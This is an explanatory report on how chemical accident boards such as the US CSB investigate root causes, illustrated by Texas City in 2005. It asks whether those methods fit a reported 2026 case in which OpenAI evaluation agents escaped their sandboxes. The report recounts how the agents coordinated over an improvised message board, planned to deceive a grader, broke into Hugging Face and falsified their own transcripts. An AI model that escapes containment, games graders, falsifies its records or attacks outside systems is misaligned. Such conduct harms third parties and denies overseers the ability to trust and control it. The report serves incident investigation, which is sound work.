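# How chemical accident boards find root causes, and whether their methods work for AI failures

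## What chemical accident boards do

A chemical accident board is a public body that investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants to prevent repeats. It cannot fine or prosecute anyone. It mainly produces reports on what happened, why, and what companies and regulators should change. The best-known example is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, which investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Developers of artificial intelligence now have accidents to explain too. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent has no physical parts, such as valves or seals, to test in a laboratory, so it is an open question how much of the boards' method for finding causes would work on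 one.

Engineers use the term process safety for the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous materials. There are a few main reasons to give such accidents separate investigators. Disasters are rare at any single plant, so a company may have none of its own to learn from until the worst one happens. They also seldom have one cause. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, says in its guiding principles for chemical safety that accidents are generally the end of a long sequence in which technical, human and organizational failures interact. An inspector checking whether someone broke a rule can answer that question long before tracing the full sequence. Sometimes nobody broke a rule because the rule was too weak, and then a regulator that investigates has to examine its own work.

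### The US Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998. Congress modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The same law required two regulators to write rules against chemical accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public and the environment around a plant, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects the workers inside it. Both regulators can penalize companies. The CSB is separate from both and says it investigates whether or not a release violated any law.

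The president fills the board's five seats, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. Its investigators include chemical and mechanical engineers and industrial safety specialists, many with years in the chemical industry. The agency is small, with just over 40 staff in January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania news outlet TribLive. By the CSB's count, since 1998 its teams have gone to roughly 180 accidents, which killed more than 200 people and injured over 1,300, and the board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. Its deadliest case, an October 2025 accident at the Accurate Energetic Systems explosives plant in McEwen, Tennessee, killed 16 workers and was still under investigation the following March, according to Safety+Health's *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’*.

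Most accidents never get a full investigation. Since March 2020 a federal rule has required plant owners and operators to report, within eight hours, any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage. The board had received 609 such reports by the end of February 2026, according to Safety+Health, or about 100 a year. Its 180 or so deployments average fewer than seven a year. The CSB's *FY 2022–2026 Strategic Plan* describes a screening process that favors accidents likely to yield recommendations useful well beyond the plant. The board publishes short summaries of some of the others.

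President Donald Trump's administrations have asked Congress to eliminate the CSB in five budget requests since 2017, and Congress refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The administration argues that the board "duplicates substantial capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Both regulators employ people who investigate chemical accidents, so their expertise overlaps somewhat with the CSB's, but their purposes overlap less. OSHA looks for breaches of its own rules, whereas the CSB can conclude that a plant complied and that the rule was at fault, and can send OSHA a recommendation.

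For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the House proposed $8.2 million for the CSB and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. In January they settled on $14 million, by votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The administration then requested no money for fiscal 2027, its sixth attempt to abolish the board, and House members took up a proposal of about $8.2 million. On May 26, while that proposal was pending, a chemical tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB opened an inquiry within a day (Chemical Processing, *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*). On June 3 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from the local representative that restored the full $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency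 Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026).

That money is not yet law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version of the relevant bill on November 12, but neither chamber has completed the annual spending bills. The government is running on a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap, lasting until February or March. Both chambers' drafts of the current one kept agencies in this part of the budget at 2026 levels, with some exceptions, according to *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). As of early December 2026, the CSB is open on temporary funding and has no final budget for the current fiscal year.

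### Other boards, and companies' own investigations

France set up its industrial-risk investigation bureau, the BEA-RI, in December 2020, the year after a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen sent a plume of smoke over the city. The bureau belongs to the environment ministry, which also oversees the inspectors of industrial sites, so it is less separate from the regulator than the CSB is.

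The Dutch Safety Board, which has operated since 2005, covers almost every field, including chemical plants, aviation and health care. It investigated the 2011 fire at the Chemie-Pack chemical packaging company in Moerdijk. It is also the only one of the three bodies with a precedent for investigating software. In 2021 it reported on security breaches that exploited a flaw in Citrix networking software. The CSB could not have taken that case, because the law limits it to accidental chemical releases.

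Companies also investigate incidents, far more often than any board does. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes guidance for these investigations. Under this guidance, a company sorts its incidents by consequence and frequency. A trained, multidisciplinary team does a formal root cause analysis of the serious ones, and one or two people do a shorter review of lesser ones. For the rest, the company only logs the data and watches for trends. The Center warns against using the process to assign blame, which it says leads to ineffective recommendations.

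A company team's main advantage over an outside board is that it knows the plant and the people who run it. But the team works for an employer that its findings could harm. AIChE notes that the legal department often takes over managing the investigation after significant injuries or when regulators may step in. Lawyers have good reasons to be involved, but because their job is to limit liability, they may be slow to record that senior managers ignored a warning. The OECD recommends that the leader of an investigation be as independent as possible of the unit being investigated. A public board goes further, because its investigations are led by someone outside the company.

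### The stages of an investigation

Manuals divide the work differently, but the sequence is much the same everywhere:

1. Report. The plant's owner or operator notifies the board.
2. Deploy. The board decides whether the case merits a team and sends one.
3. Preserve evidence. Investigators secure equipment, electronic data and paper records before weather, cleanup or fading memories spoil them.
4. Reconstruct. They interview witnesses, send parts and chemical samples to independent laboratories, and build a chronology.
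5. Analyze causes. They test possible scenarios against the evidence and work back from each event to the reasons for it.
6. Recommend. Staff draft a report with proposed changes, and the board members vote on it.
7. Follow up. Staff track what the recipients do, and the board votes on whether to close each recommendation.

The stages overlap in practice. In the OECD's account, investigators interview eyewitnesses and draft scenarios before anyone can safely enter the site. The OECD also warns that if a team settles on too few scenarios this early, it may collect only the evidence that fits them. Partly for that reason, the final report should document which explanations the investigators discarded and why.

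### Causes and barriers

Suppose a pump at a chemical plant moves a flammable solvent. The seal around its shaft wears out and solvent leaks onto the floor. Sparks from a grinding tool ignite the vapor, and the fire burns the worker using the tool.

The *immediate cause* is the event that directly set off the harm, here the sparks that lit the solvent. A *causal factor* is any event or condition without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less severe. The worn seal and the grinding are causal factors, and so is a gas detector that a technician had switched off for repair, since an alarm would have sent the worker away. A *root cause* is an underlying, correctable reason why a causal factor existed, usually in how people designed or managed the work. Perhaps managers had doubled the time between seal inspections to save money, and nobody had reviewed the effect on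 safety. A new seal repairs one pump, while a rule that an engineer must review any change to the inspection schedule protects all of them. AIChE likewise says that fixing causal factors makes similar incidents rarer or milder, and that fixing root causes does so for whole categories of incident.

A *barrier* is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. The gas detector is a barrier, and so is a permit system that forbids grinding near flammable liquids. Investigators list the barriers that should have interrupted the sequence and find out why each one failed.

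Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The CSB writes that root causes are usually deficiencies in safety management, but can be any factor whose absence would have prevented the accident. Read literally, that definition would make both the worn seal and the grinding root causes. The OECD's definition is stricter. It asks for causes whose correction would prevent the same or a similar accident, but investigators must still judge how similar an accident has to be.

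Two recent cases show the difference between an immediate cause and the causes behind it. In June 2025 flammable gas flowed back into a furnace at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, and exploded, causing damage that Shell put at $95 million. gHale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, traces the backflow to valves that had been opened inadvertently. That is the immediate cause, but it doesn't explain why the plant's design and procedures allowed such a mistake. At Longview, an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). If the tank's condition turns out to be a causal factor, the root cause will probably be in how the mill handled that finding.

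### Training and running an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that come out of training and are not chosen by hand. A large model has many billions of them.

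Developers usually begin training a model by having it predict the next token at each point in an enormous body of text and code. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 2 percent, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a discussion of how to repair a program or how to break into one. The developer then trains it further on examples of the answers it should give.

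The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a reward more likely. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a grader scores each attempt, often by running automatic tests. The training software then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. In a common form, one score covers the whole attempt. Suppose three of ten attempts pass, but one of them passes because the model altered the tests. Unless the grader catches it, training reinforces the tampering along with the genuine repairs. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints.

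A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that can act on a computer. The program gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model typically writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The record of instructions, reasoning, actions and results is called the transcript. Developers add barriers, such as limits on which networks the agent can reach or a second model that checks for dangerous actions.

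People wrote much of this system, including the training software, the network limits, many of the graders and the program that runs the commands. An investigator can read that code line by line, much as one would check a plant's control system. But the agent's choice to run a particular command comes from its weights, which contain no readable instruction to look for another way out when a network is closed. An agent that has this tendency learned it. Developers influence tendencies through training data, rewards and written instructions, and then test the model to see the result. Even then, the same instructions can lead to different actions on two runs.

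The terms used for the pump still apply, up to a point. A harmful command can be the immediate cause, a gap in the network limits can be a failed barrier, and a learned tendency can be a causal factor. The root cause can lie in how the developer designed the training or supervised the work. But a learned tendency is harder to measure than the wear on a seal, which a laboratory can measure under a microscope. Methods for reading a tendency directly from a model's weights give only a partial picture so far, so investigators mostly have to infer it from what the model does in the accident and in later experiments.

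## Two accidents: Texas City in 2005 and Hugging Face in 2026

### The tower at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, about 30 miles southeast of Houston, was the company's largest. One of its 29 refining units, the isomerization unit, rearranged molecules to make higher-octane ingredients for gasoline. On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting part of this unit after a month of maintenance when it released a cloud of flammable vapor, which exploded. Two years later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) voted 5–0 to approve its final report and described the explosion as the worst US industrial accident since 1990.

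The restart centered on a 170-foot distillation tower. In normal operation, pumps feed liquid hydrocarbons into the middle of the tower and a furnace heats the liquid at the bottom. The lighter part boils off and leaves through a pipe at the top. The heavier part collects in a shallow pool at the bottom and drains through a valve to storage tanks.

An instrument called a level transmitter measured the depth of that pool and sent the reading to the control room. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, the transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower, so the operators had no reading above that height. One alarm was supposed to sound when the liquid reached 7.6 feet, and a second, independent alarm at 7.9 feet. A glass gauge on the side of the tower should have let workers check the level by eye, but dark residue had made it unreadable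 for years.

If the pressure rose too high, three relief valves would open and send the excess to a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches such releases. The drum had a vent stack more than 110 feet high that opened straight into the air, with no flare to burn flammable gas before it could drift away.

Some of this equipment was already out of order. Before the restart, operators reported that the level transmitter gave inaccurate readings, but supervisors put off the repair until afterward. On March 22, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there was no time to finish.

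An operator on the night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09, but the second failed to sound. The operator stopped when the transmitter read 99 percent, which should have meant about nine feet of liquid, but the CSB later calculated that the tower held about 13 feet. The written procedure specified a reading of 50 percent, but operators often went higher because running short of liquid could damage the furnace. The night shift then paused the restart. It wrote one line in the log for the day shift, that it had brought some liquid into the unit, and did not record which steps it had completed.

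The day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m. After a mix-up over instructions, probably about which storage tanks were full, the control room operator believed the heavy liquid should not go to storage and kept the outlet valve closed. Liquid was soon entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day and little or none was leaving, although a faulty flow reading indicated that some was. At 10:47 the shift's only supervisor with experience of the unit left because of a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over.

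Over the next few hours the level on the control room screen fell slowly while the real level climbed.

| Time on March 23 | Level shown by the transmitter | Level calculated after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 a.m. | 8.95 feet (99%) | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet (93%) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

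The control room operator thought the falling level readings were normal, since the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up. The first alarm stayed on the whole time, but crews had run the tower for hours with that alarm active in earlier restarts.

By 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid had compressed the nitrogen left in the system, and the pressure reached 33 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed the pressure to overheating, which had happened in earlier restarts. They vented some gas and turned down the furnace. The control room operator, concerned that no heavy liquid was leaving, also began to open the outlet valve, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59.

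At first the outflow made things worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents heated up quickly, expanded and began to boil. At about 1:14 p.m. they spilled into the pipe at the top.

That pipe ran 148 feet down the side of the tower to the relief valves. As it filled, the weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and all three opened. Roughly 51,900 gallons went through them in six minutes, but the drum and its stack could hold only 22,800. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, and the rest filled the drum and stack and shot out of the top in a geyser that witnesses estimated at 20 feet high. The drum's own high-level alarm did not register until the explosion.

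About 7,600 gallons escaped from the stack. The falling liquid broke into droplets and evaporated into a cloud that spread across the unit. A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet from the drum, and witnesses noticed its engine race as the vapor reached it. The CSB concluded that the truck most likely ignited the vapor. The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m., about six minutes after the valves opened, before anyone could sound the emergency alarm.

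BP had placed temporary office trailers beside the unit for contractors who were doing maintenance elsewhere in the refinery. The nearest stood 121 feet from the drum. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near these trailers, including 12 of the 20 people inside one double-wide trailer. None of the contractors in the area was essential to the restart. The explosion injured another 180 workers, 66 of them seriously, and broke windows three-quarters of a mile away. Officials told 43,000 people to stay indoors. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

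### The ExploitGym test

The intrusion into Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. The two fullest accounts of it, both dated August 26, 2026, are a technical report by OpenAI and an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

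The test was a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks drawn from real software flaws. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 a component of Chrome and related web browsers, and 193 the core of the Linux operating system.

For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, which may only crash the program. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit, an attack that lets it run unauthorized commands on a separate target system. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a "flag," a piece of data on the target that it should be able to reach only through such an attack. Under the published rules, a second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the first agent took a shortcut, such as using an easier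 flaw.

Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, because a real flaw doesn't always give an attacker useful control. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30 to 40 percent, according to Wijk and colleagues. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI uses tests like this to measure the most a model can do, so it switched off several safeguards that apply to its products. The agents ran without classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking. They also lacked the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and no second model checked risky actions before they happened. Wang and colleagues had also disabled safeguards in their main experiments. In the task instructions, the agents were still told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other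 approach would fail.

The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep each agent away from the internet and other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service, its own installation of Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes all used this service, and through it they reached one another and eventually the internet.

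OpenAI tested two models in these runs. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

### From notes in May to a restart in July

The agents had started using the shared service in unintended ways months earlier, during training. OpenAI found that an agent first wrote a file to it on April 20. On May 12 an agent needed a protein database file for a task but could not reach it, so it left a note on the service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents came across such notes and began to write their own, and over time the notes grew into an improvised message board.

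By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but training continued.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw and gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alert. Responding staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

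The agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline late on July 4. An investigation found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control. OpenAI shut the service down on July 5 and brought a rebuilt version online on July 6. OpenAI also removed the shared password that agents had used to gain control, blocked the flaws it had found and reported the main one to the software's maker. The rebuild wiped the old message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating.

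OpenAI allowed the evaluations to resume on July 7. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

### The intrusion

Agents were leaving one another messages again by that afternoon. The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. The agent had concluded that its assigned flaw could not give it the flag, and it had noticed traces of other agents in the shared service. Wijk and colleagues counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents within three hours of that first message.

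The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. Submitting those answers would have earned full marks, because OpenAI apparently never set up the second check in the published rules. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to examine their transcripts, so they spent days on ways to deceive a grader that did not exist. One agent with an especially large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients passed work on to others.

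The two reports differ on why the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In its first public explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, the company similarly said the models had inferred that Hugging Face held the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and that many had already decided their tasks had no solution. Their explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags before the attack began. Some agents may still have been looking for solutions.

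On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on July 11 the same agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets to obtain confidential data from one of its servers. After another agent reproduced and shared the result, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. At about 4 p.m. UTC an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

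About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the workers, the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They also downloaded four private code repositories, read some private datasets and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Some agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

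A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, since the agents showed no sign of expecting it. The rest continued with less activity until July 13, when Hugging Face locked them out.

### Two companies, one incident

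Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system." The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It had replaced the stolen credentials it knew of, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police and other authorities.

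The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. It did not yet suspect its own agents, which were still running. On July 19, agents in the ExploitGym evaluations gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face accident, but an alert about it prompted OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

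On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already canceled two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on July 21, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model.

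### How the two accidents differ

The two accidents differ greatly in severity and are comparable mainly as problems for an investigator. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known physical harm, and its direct effects were copied data, stolen credentials and machines that engineers had to rebuild.

The two accidents also unfolded at different speeds. At Texas City, the explosion came 11 hours after liquid first entered the tower, and the crew had only about six minutes to act once the relief valves opened. The Hugging Face intrusion took three days, but it came about nine weeks after the first request on the improvised message board, with an alert, an outage and a restart in between. The explosion was obvious to everyone at the refinery, but OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion until a week after it ended.

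The Texas City accident happened in one process unit, where a small crew controlled equipment with a fixed layout. The Hugging Face intrusion came from hundreds of agents that shared discoveries and divided up the work, so no agent's transcript contains the whole sequence. Unlike the liquid in the Texas City tower, the agents also adapted to attempts to stop them. On July 6, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and agents found a new one within two days.

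## Preserving evidence and rebuilding the sequence of events

Before investigators can explain an accident, they have to establish what happened and in what order. At a chemical plant, much of the evidence is physical, and fire, rain and cleanup crews start destroying it immediately. When an AI agent fails, nearly all the evidence is data, which a company can delete, overwrite or withhold. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also falsified some of the data.

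### Evidence at a chemical plant

Firefighters and plant crews have to make the site safe before anyone investigates, which may mean closing valves or pulling down a damaged wall. Investigators therefore ask them what they touched, and photograph everything else before anyone moves it. Ideally, one person then controls who enters, and each item that leaves the site gets a label and a written record of everyone who has held it.

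Investigators collect evidence roughly in the order it will disappear. Spilled liquid evaporates, and rain washes away chemical residue. Some instruments overwrite all but their latest readings. Broken metal corrodes, which can hide the marks that show how it failed. Witnesses forget details, or talk to each other until their accounts merge. Company paperwork usually lasts longest, so it can wait, as long as someone has told the company to keep all of it.

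Interviewers meet witnesses early and separately, and ask what they saw before showing them any data that might influence their answers. At Texas City, witnesses described the geyser from the stack and the racing engine of the pickup truck. Operators can also explain what was normal. Crews at Texas City often filled the tower above the specified level, which investigators could not have learned from the written procedure.

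A plant's control computers store timestamped instrument readings, and investigators copy them as soon as they can. The readings may be wrong, as the level readings were at Texas City, where the CSB had to calculate the real level.

Investigators send suspect parts, such as the Texas City alarm that failed to sound, to a laboratory. Some tests, such as cutting open a valve, destroy the part and can't be repeated, so the investigators, the company and the manufacturer agree on a written protocol beforehand. It lists the steps, starting with those that do no damage, such as X-rays, and lets each party send someone to watch.

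Investigators assemble this evidence into a timeline in which every entry has a time, an event and a source. The sources let people later tell measured events from guesses. If a witness puts an alarm at 1:10 and the control system logged it at 1:14, the investigators record both times and look for a reason for the difference, such as a slow clock.

### The dispute at West

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public. The CSB sent a team of 18 investigators and other experts within a day, but the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and the Texas fire marshal's office controlled the site for about four weeks because they were investigating a possible arson.

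A month after the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) complained to Senator Barbara Boxer, chair of the Senate's environment committee. It wrote that the ATF at first kept CSB investigators off the site, then gave them limited access days later. In return, the CSB had to agree not to interview witnesses, which delayed its interviews by almost three weeks. When its first witness arrived on May 7, four armed agents took him away for about four hours of further questioning.

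Meanwhile the ATF searched the wreckage with cranes and bulldozers. According to the letter, it removed lumps of leftover ammonium nitrate that might have shown how the material became sensitive enough to explode. CSB staff saw company papers, possibly including unique records of the chemicals stored there, blowing around in the rain. The ATF also measured the crater, refused to share the measurements and then dug the crater up. Blast experts can use a crater's size to estimate how much material exploded, but the CSB could no longer measure this one itself.

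The letter gives only one side, and the CSB wrote it partly to get the senator's help. The ATF had a legitimate reason to be there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) describes the dispute more mildly, as a criminal investigation that limited access and delayed evidence collection, chemical tests and interviews. The board later tested fertilizer samples and published many findings. But it offered three possible scenarios for the detonation, and said only that the wooden storage bins and the lack of sprinklers "plausibly contributed." An explosion of that size itself destroys a lot of evidence, so it is hard to know how much more certain the CSB could have been with an undisturbed site.

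The ATF was investigating what had started the fire, and in May 2016 it announced that someone had set it deliberately. During its search for the cause, the ATF destroyed evidence relevant to the CSB's investigation of why the fire had turned into a detonation.

OpenAI's staff faced a similar conflict when they repaired their systems. In early July they rebuilt the shared software service, which also held the agents' message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage before replacing it, but the replacement started empty. Wijk and colleagues saw none of the old board's messages and only one transcript from before the change. It is unclear whether the old messages survive in the stored copy.

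The cleanup on July 20 changed much more. OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. They could hardly have waited, since agents had just taken control of parts of the company's infrastructure. Responders at a burning plant face the same problem, and the practical answer in both cases is to record what they can before changing it. OpenAI did copy the main message board that day.

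### What to keep from an AI system

Most kinds of evidence at a plant have a rough counterpart in an AI system.

| At a chemical plant | For an AI agent | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Control-system readings | Transcripts, and separate logs from the tools and servers the agent used | Routine deletion, crashes, tampering |
| Operating procedures and shift instructions | Prompts, including the developer's standing instructions | Newer versions replace them |
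| The failed part | The checkpoint that was running | Deletion, or limits on who may use it |
| Design and maintenance records | Training data, reward records and notes on each change to the model | Deletion, or no record of which checkpoint they belong to |
| Valve positions, residue and debris | The state of the sandbox and shared services | Engineers rebuild the machines |
| Interviews with operators and managers | Interviews with researchers, security staff and managers | Memories fade |

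Reward records are the scores that a model's attempts earned during training. Along with the training transcripts, they can show whether a behavior seen in the accident was rewarded during training.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as a safety filter or the program that runs the model's commands. Each record should include the time, anonymized identifiers for the user and session, and the component's name. For each tool, developers should also record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

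For the model itself, they ask for the exact version and its settings, including the random seed, a number that lets engineers repeat the same random choices. They also ask developers to document the training data and methods and to log changes between versions. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Testing an explanation like that requires a record of every change.

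Complete logs are expensive to store and full of private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest that public incident reports contain redacted logs, while investigators can request the full ones. Developers would keep full logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation begins or if the agent's task is risky from the start. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. In the Hugging Face case, 69 days passed between the first request on the improvised message board and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. Under a 30-day limit on internal records, the earliest ones would have been deleted before that discovery.

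### Rebuilding the Hugging Face intrusion

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285, along with a copy of the main message board. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once reassembled.

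To learn how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board on their second visit and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The original selection came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which had missed most of the agents involved.

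For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, for any transcript from the ExploitGym runs that contained the message board's address. It returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and this time traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to a particular agent but not a specific action. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. Much of the gap came from crashes that had wiped parts of an agent's record, or from transcripts that ended early.

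If 93 of 100 sampled messages can be traced, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. Investigators can only sample messages that still exist, so the test would miss any that had been deleted. They saw agents try to delete messages and found no case where one succeeded. But agents had gained administrator access to the service by July 19, a day before OpenAI made the copy, and the investigators had no transcripts from that day. Agents also used other channels, including files on outside services, although these probably carried a small share of the traffic.

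Even so, this is an unusually good check on completeness, and it changed the result. The investigators didn't discover that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts until the third visit, when they had the larger collection.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, which a plant's control system records routinely. They had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of each action within the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the rest by counting steps. If an agent saw 2:00 and then, ten steps later, 2:10, they assigned 2:05 to the fifth step. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbors. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent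 were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. The published times are good enough to put the main events in order, but not always to determine which of two agents had an idea first.

The two published accounts still differ on some details. OpenAI says the agent that found Hugging Face credentials on July 10 posted 14 of them, while Wijk and colleagues describe two working credentials. Both may be right, since many of the 14 could have been invalid. An investigator would still want to trace each number to its source.

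The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about how the agents behaved and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI's own response was outside the agreed scope, so these conversations did not serve the same purpose as interviews with operators and supervisors at a plant. For example, the report by Wijk and colleagues does not explain why on-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation could continue.

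### Falsified transcripts

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to change what the transcripts would show. On July 9 an agent shared a method for adding false text to a command's recorded output. Two days later, others worked out how to replace the output altogether, and then how to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran a different one. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL," but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST."

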